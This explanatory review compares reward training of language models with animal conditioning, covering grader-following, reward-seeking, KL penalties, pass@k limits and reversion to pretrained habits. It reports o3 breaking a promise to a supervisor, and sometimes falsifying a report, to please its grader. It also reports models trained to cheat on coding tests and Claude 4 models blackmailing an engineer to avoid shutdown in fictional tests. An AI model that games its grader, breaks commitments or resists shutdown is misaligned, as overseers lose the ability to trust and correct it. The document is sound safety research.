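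The documents had to describe the grader and another party as having conflicting preferences. When the researchers described only one party's preference, models often inferred that other parties shared it, so a model that wanted to help users might also have adopted the style the grader preferred. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method identified the right party in nearly every case, but failed for the user-pleasing model on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to that model's training, since the model they started from already leaned toward the grader.

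They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and European law, the results changed comparatively little.

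In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time, so the change came mostly from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

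Højmark and colleagues also examined models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, documents about the grader shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and the behaviour of the version trained to cheat by 86. The difference was smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, where the original shifted by 2 points and the cheating version by 15.

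The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post about work done during a course, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training. The effect did not appear. This counts against the idea that reward training always makes a language model follow its grader. It doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many respects, including their training tasks.

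### Whether the grade is the sign or the goal

A model that pursues high grades can be compared to either a sign-tracking or a goal-tracking animal. Developers intend a high grade to indicate good work, so a model that pursues the grade and neglects the work seems to be sign-tracking. But in the learning algorithm, reward takes the place of food, so a model that works out how to get more reward resembles a goal-tracking rat, which goes to the food cup.

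Devaluation offers a way to choose between these descriptions. Goal-tracking usually adjusts as soon as an animal learns that the food has lost its value, while sign-tracking adjusts less. The experiment with synthetic documents similarly changes what the model believes about the outcome and observes its response without any new reward. The late version of o3 adjusted a great deal, behaving like a goal-tracker whose goal was the grade.

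A model that had fixed on a sign would be less flexible. For example, it might have learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped because this once raised its score, and it might keep doing so after learning that the grader now penalised it. Højmark and colleagues draw the same distinction between a narrow cheating habit and a general tendency to do what the grader rewards. From the developers' point of view, both count as proxy attachment, because the model pursues something other than the good work they meant to reward.

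Developers can correct the CoinRun agent by moving the coin, so that running to the end no longer earns reward. A model that follows its grader is much harder to correct in this way. It gives the same answers and earns the same reward as a well-intentioned model when the grader rewards what the developers want, and it earns more when the grader makes a mistake. Omission training would not help, because developers can penalise a behaviour only by changing what the grader rewards, and the model could then follow the changed grader.

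The grade may not be the final goal either. A model might value high grades for their own sake, or it might seek them to stop training from changing some other aim. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because both make behaviour depend on the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally. As in CoinRun, several possible targets all lead to the same reward in training.

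### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people wrongly assume a reward-trained agent will want reward. In a policy-gradient update, the reward only determines how much more likely an action becomes. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action, whether or not that computation involved any thought of reward.

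Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward comes, so the update strengthens its tendency to pick up rubbish. Suppose the robot later understands what the button does. Pressing the button would train it to press the button more, but its training so far gives it no reason to want that. It would gain such a reason only if it first pressed the button, or thought about reward, and an update then strengthened that action or thought.

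CoinRun illustrates Turner's account well, because the agent learned to run to the right and largely ignored the coin, let alone the reward of 10 for reaching it. The account also resembles Thorndike's law of effect, in which satisfaction strengthens a response without the animal having to expect anything. But devaluation experiments show the limits of that law. Rats press less for pellets that have been devalued, so they must have learned to represent the outcome as well. A learner that starts without representing reward could also come to represent it.

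A language model easily meets the condition in Turner's argument. Its training text covers reinforcement learning and graders, so it may well think about its grader before any update favours doing so. If the thought then helps it earn reward, training will strengthen the thought like any other useful step. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5 that suggests the thought can help. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This result is compatible with Turner's account of what reward does to a network, but it weakens his forecast about what trained systems will usually want.

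The variety of the training tasks may also matter. A trick that works in one task is reinforced only in that task, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can help in all of them. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, such reasoning can take over even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers hope these measurements will help test the still mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

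If variety does favour reward-seeking, developers face a trade-off, because variety can also stop agents from pursuing narrower proxies. Varied training stopped the CoinRun agents from running past the coin by separating the coin from the end of the level. In a language model, variety also separates a high grade from every narrower feature that used to accompany it, which may leave the grade itself as the most reliable target.

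Steven Byrnes describes a similar trade-off in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), an essay about hypothetical AI systems that learn somewhat like brains. Reward keeps reshaping such a system's desires so that they predict reward more and more accurately. If this goes on too long, the system comes to want whatever the reward function rewards, errors included, which leads to specification gaming. Stopping too soon leaves it with desires that happened to form early and may not fit what the designers wanted. Byrnes thinks switching off all such learning at a fixed time is too crude. He suggests that blocking particular updates in particular situations might work better, but the system's desires would then depend heavily on the order in which it learned things.

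The late version of o3 fits the first of these dangers. Brown and Young's agents fit the second, because they kept old goals that later training had never penalised. Omission-trained pigeons fit neither, because they keep pecking through a thousand trials in which the reward correctly penalises pecking. Byrnes's trade-off assumes that more reward learning would eventually change the behaviour, but for most of those pigeons it apparently did not.

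## Whether reward-trained language models revert to what pretraining taught them

The Brelands' pigs replaced a trained response with rooting, which pigs do without training. A language model also has many behaviours before reward training, because in pretraining it learned to continue almost any kind of text, including text that is wrong, rude or dishonest. If reward training worked like animal training, a model might learn to give accurate, polite answers and later go back to writing like its pretraining text.

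### Pretraining as a counterpart to instinct

The comparison with trained animals best explains where behaviour comes from. Staddon and Simmelhag distinguished the processes that produce behaviours from the reward that selects among them. In a language model, pretraining is the process that produces behaviours, because it gives every possible answer some probability before the first reward.

The comparison with animals is weaker on what happens to the old behaviour. A pig that has deposited a thousand coins presumably still has the same inherited machinery for rooting. In a language model, the same weights hold the habits learned in pretraining and those learned from reward, and every update from reward changes those weights. Reward training can therefore weaken the mechanism that produces a pretrained habit, although it may only make the habit rare.

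The triggers differ too. A coin seems to prompt rooting because it predicts food, whereas pretraining ties habits to kinds of text. For example, a prompt that reads like the opening of a thriller makes the model more likely to continue the thriller.

Researchers say models "revert" in several quite different situations. The table groups these by what changes before the old behaviour appears, and only the situation in the last row is instinctive drift.

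| What changes beforehand | Animal example | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The reward stops, or favours something else | Pigeons return to responses they learned earlier once food stops | A safety-trained model gives harmful answers after further training on other data |
| The situation | Chickens chase the ball once the trainers remove the cage | A model that behaves well in chat behaves badly when it controls an email account |
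| Neither | Pigs root their coins although carrying them still earns food sooner | A model masters a task, then returns to older habits while the same answers still earn reward |

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Some developers build a preference for the old behaviour into the training itself. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback typically includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is there because a model that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. Training then maximises

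E[r(a)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(a) is the reward for answer *a*, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero when the two policies agree, and large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference policy would rarely give.

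The policy that maximises this expression is

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

The new probabilities are the old ones, each multiplied by exp(r(a)/β), then rescaled so they sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as the reference policy tilted toward high reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. One has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.01, and the other has a reward of 0 and a starting probability of 0.99. At β = 0.2, the rewarded answer's weight is 0.01 × 148.4, or 1.48, and the other's stays at 0.99. The rewarded answer therefore ends with a probability of 1.48/2.47, or about 0.60.

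| Weight of the penalty, β | Factor for the rewarded answer, exp(1/β) | Its final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.99 |

The outcome depends heavily on β because the penalty is β times the divergence, and a model that always gave the rewarded answer would have a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. The penalty would be 2.3 at β = 0.5, which is more than the reward, but only 0.46 at β = 0.1.

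With β at 0.5, the model forgoes 93 percent of the available reward indefinitely, even if it has learned exactly which answer earns it. In this respect it resembles Dayan and colleagues' model pigeon, which has a fixed bias toward pecking. The language model's old habits persist because its designers reward it for keeping them.

With β fixed, though, the penalty can't produce a decline like the pigs'. Its strength depends only on β and on how far the model has moved from the reference, not on how long training has run. In the example with β = 0.2, the rewarded answer's probability climbs from 0.01 to 0.60 and stops there, because the average update shrinks to zero at the optimum. A decline would require raising β partway through training. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, would eventually take the probability from above 0.99 down to 0.07. Some training programs adjust β automatically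 to keep the divergence near a target, so anyone looking for drift would have to rule this out.

If the reference model is the fine-tuned model, the penalty favours that model's habits, which include pretrained habits only where fine-tuning did not change them.

Researchers differ in whether they use the penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes it as typical of current methods and warns that training without any such constraint often ends in incoherent text. But the penalty also holds a model back when the task requires a large change, and researchers who train models to reason sometimes drop it for that reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues did so in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) when they compared six training algorithms. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention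 in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes a version of the penalty that lets the total probability of correct answers rise freely and restricts only how the model divides that probability among them. In the two-answer example, this would remove the shortfall at β = 0.2.

Even without the penalty, pretraining can determine which of several successful strategies a model ends up using. In a theoretical analysis, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that an unpenalised model collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start of reinforcement learning. But all of these strategies earn the reward, whereas the pigs' rooting delayed their food.

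### Whether reward adds abilities or selects among old ones

Reward training partly determines how much of the pretrained repertoire survives. Yue and colleagues studied this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. With a large *k*, this measure can detect abilities that almost never show in a single try. For example, a model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent, chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

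Suppose a pretrained model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of two problems on a single try. Reward training raises the chance to 90 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a single try rises from 1 to 45 percent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries falls from 92 to 50 percent.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one try, but the models they started from overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. In one training run, the success rate on a single try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the success rate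 within 256 tries gradually fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate the starting model's score, so the researchers read its reasoning on very hard questions from a school mathematics test. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions it had answered correctly. They also found that the starting model already gave a high probability to the reward-trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

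Later studies disagree about how general the result is. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) broadly supports it. It compares 20 reward-trained models with their starting models and attributes most of the improvement to finishing within the length limit and answering more reliably. The trained models rarely solved problems that their starting models got wrong in all eight tries. This rarity is more significant because even a starting model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each try would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time.

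*AuXSpec* (2026) found the opposite for a model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3 percent of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 85.7 percent for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar gain in agents that search for information. After three rounds of training, an agent's best result in two tries was better than the original model's best in sixteen.

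Longer or better-organised training may explain some of the disagreement. *AuXSpec* cites work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what models could solve, especially where the starting model was weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a planned sequence of problems often improves results whether a model gets few tries or many. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models that had not finished pretraining, and improved their results on both 1 try and 32. It concludes that the effect depends on the whole sequence of training stages.

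Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the starting model can already do. In experiments on three small models, using tasks that combine several simple skills, some models had every skill and still did not improve, because they never happened to produce a complete solution for the reward to strengthen. A modest number of worked examples gave the models some chance of producing complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then helped a great deal. Animal trainers shape behaviour in steps for the same reason, since an animal may never produce the full behaviour on its own. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a large improvement on the starting model can take exponentially many rewarded attempts.

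So a pretrained model's abilities seem to strongly influence what reward can teach, but not to set a fixed ceiling. None of these experiments found a relapse into pretrained behavior. Where the range of solvable problems shrank, the model was losing abilities it had before reward training, which is roughly the reverse of instinctive drift. But a model that fails 256 times may still have a very small chance of succeeding, so the failures don't prove that training erased the ability.

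### Old behaviour after the training changes

Trained behaviour can be easy to undo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models have a kind of elasticity that returns them toward their pretrained behaviour. They tested two signs of it, which they call resistance and rebound.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned three models on each of three datasets and saved a copy of the model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, was lower when the model was trained back toward its earlier state, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. This is only indirect evidence of elasticity, because loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable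 answers.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text (positive film reviews or safe answers to questions), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more desirable text scored higher at first, but a small amount of opposite training made their scores fall faster and end lower than those of models that had seen less. In all the models, scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

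Their explanation is that a small amount of new training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as a stiff spring stretches less than a weak one under the same force. If the pretraining text were 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. But the theorem assumes a model that learns from all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. The theory also doesn't fully explain the rebound results. If all the models were returning to the same pretrained behaviour, their scores should have converged, yet the models with the most desirable training ended up lowest.

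The second round of training also rewarded the model, in effect, for the opposite behaviour. A trainer who started feeding pigs for rooting would expect them to stop carrying coins. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, cites work by Qi and colleagues as evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can remove safety training. This is a purer case of relapse, because nothing in such data teaches a model to be unsafe. But the training that favoured safe answers has stopped by then, so this case too is closer to that of the pigeons whose old responses return when food stops.

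### Situations that the safety training left out

A model can also show pretrained behaviour in situations that its later training never covered. *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), investigates a case of this. In fictional tests, the company's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

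The researchers considered three causes. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training on other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap that expectations from pretraining filled. They now favour the third. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, while the tests let the model use tools and act on its own. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

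Two results support this. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the test was not named Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly attached to the Claude character. The researchers also trained a base model on stories in which AIs behave well and invented documents about Claude's principles, then gave it general chat training. In the best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. The later training was of the same general kind, so the improvement must have come mostly from changing what the base model had learned about AI characters.

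Kutasov and colleagues call the failure a reversion to the pretraining prior, but the model may never have learned to behave well in that setting, in which case the failure was not a reversion. The closest parallel in trained animals is the Brelands' baseball chickens.

Attempts to fix the problem also show how narrowly a model can learn. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller dataset, in which people faced the ethical dilemmas and the AI advised them, worked as well as a large set of these improved examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on cases resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone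 in them, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models that had not received this training.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training still often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious weakness in current training, but a different problem from instinctive drift.

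### Relapse while the same reward continues

None of these studies documents a model that mastered a rewarded behaviour and then reverted to a pretrained habit while the task and reward stayed the same. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because none of the studies was designed to look for it.

The closest case is in *ARMOR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning continued into the phase where models begin to over-optimise. Performance fell as the model concentrated on a few "shortcut" answers and dropped more general ways of reasoning. The penalty for diverging from the reference model did little to prevent this, because the shortcuts already had some probability under that model. If a shortcut has a probability of 0.2 under the reference model, a model that uses only that shortcut has a divergence of just ln 5, or about 1.6, however many good strategies it has abandoned.

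This looks like drift because an available behaviour replaces a better one as training continues. But the reference in these experiments was the best policy found so far, so the shortcuts may not have come from pretraining. In over-optimisation, the training reward also usually keeps rising while performance on the real task gets worse. If that happened here, the shortcuts were earning reward, and the case is closer to specification gaming than to drift.

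Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a broader Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that a well-behaved AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour with the same imperfect tests. In one of their toy models, small random changes occasionally make a system less aligned. Each time an alignment detector flags a problem, training to improve the system's score makes the system slightly more aligned and the detector slightly less accurate. Real alignment can then decline while measured alignment stays high.

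Clymer and colleagues' hypothesis differs from instinctive drift in two respects. The random changes don't particularly tend toward older behaviour, and the system keeps scoring well, whereas the pigs visibly earned less food. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. They point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in harmlessness or honesty, still reasons in a mostly benign way. Most of the misalignment they have seen looks like the behaviour of characters in pretraining text or like behaviour that reinforcement learning directly rewarded.

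The experiments at Anthropic offer some evidence against a relapse like the pigs'. Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a smaller Claude model further reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. Three of the versions had first trained on the documents about Claude's principles. The benefits of that earlier training survived, and the models' behaviour continued to improve. The reward favoured good behaviour throughout, as food had favoured carrying the coin, but the models did not return to their old habits. The pigs took weeks or months to decline, however, so a longer run might have ended differently.

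GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, which also makes a large relapse unlikely. If all the answers earn the same reward, the prompt gives no signal to maintain the trained behaviour, and a pretrained habit could gradually return through random changes or a penalty that favours the reference model. But its return would restore the signal. Suppose there are eight answers per prompt, and the trained answer earns 1 while the habit earns nothing. If the habit appears in 1 percent of answers, about 8 percent of groups will contain at least one failure for training to correct. If it appears in 10 percent, about 57 percent will. The correction gets stronger as the habit returns, so the habit should stay rare unless something else also grows during training, as the coin's value as a signal may have grown for the pigs.

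A researcher could test for drift by continuing to train a model long after its reward has levelled off, keeping the tasks, reward function and β the same. They would regularly record the reward, how often a chosen pretrained habit appears, and how probable the model's answers are under the original pretrained model. If the model were drifting, the reward would fall while the other two measures rose. If the reward fell and the answers became less probable under the pretrained model, unstable training would be the more likely explanation. If the habit returned while the reward held steady or rose, the reward might be favouring the habit. Apollo Research's method of measuring the pressures on a trait could help check this.
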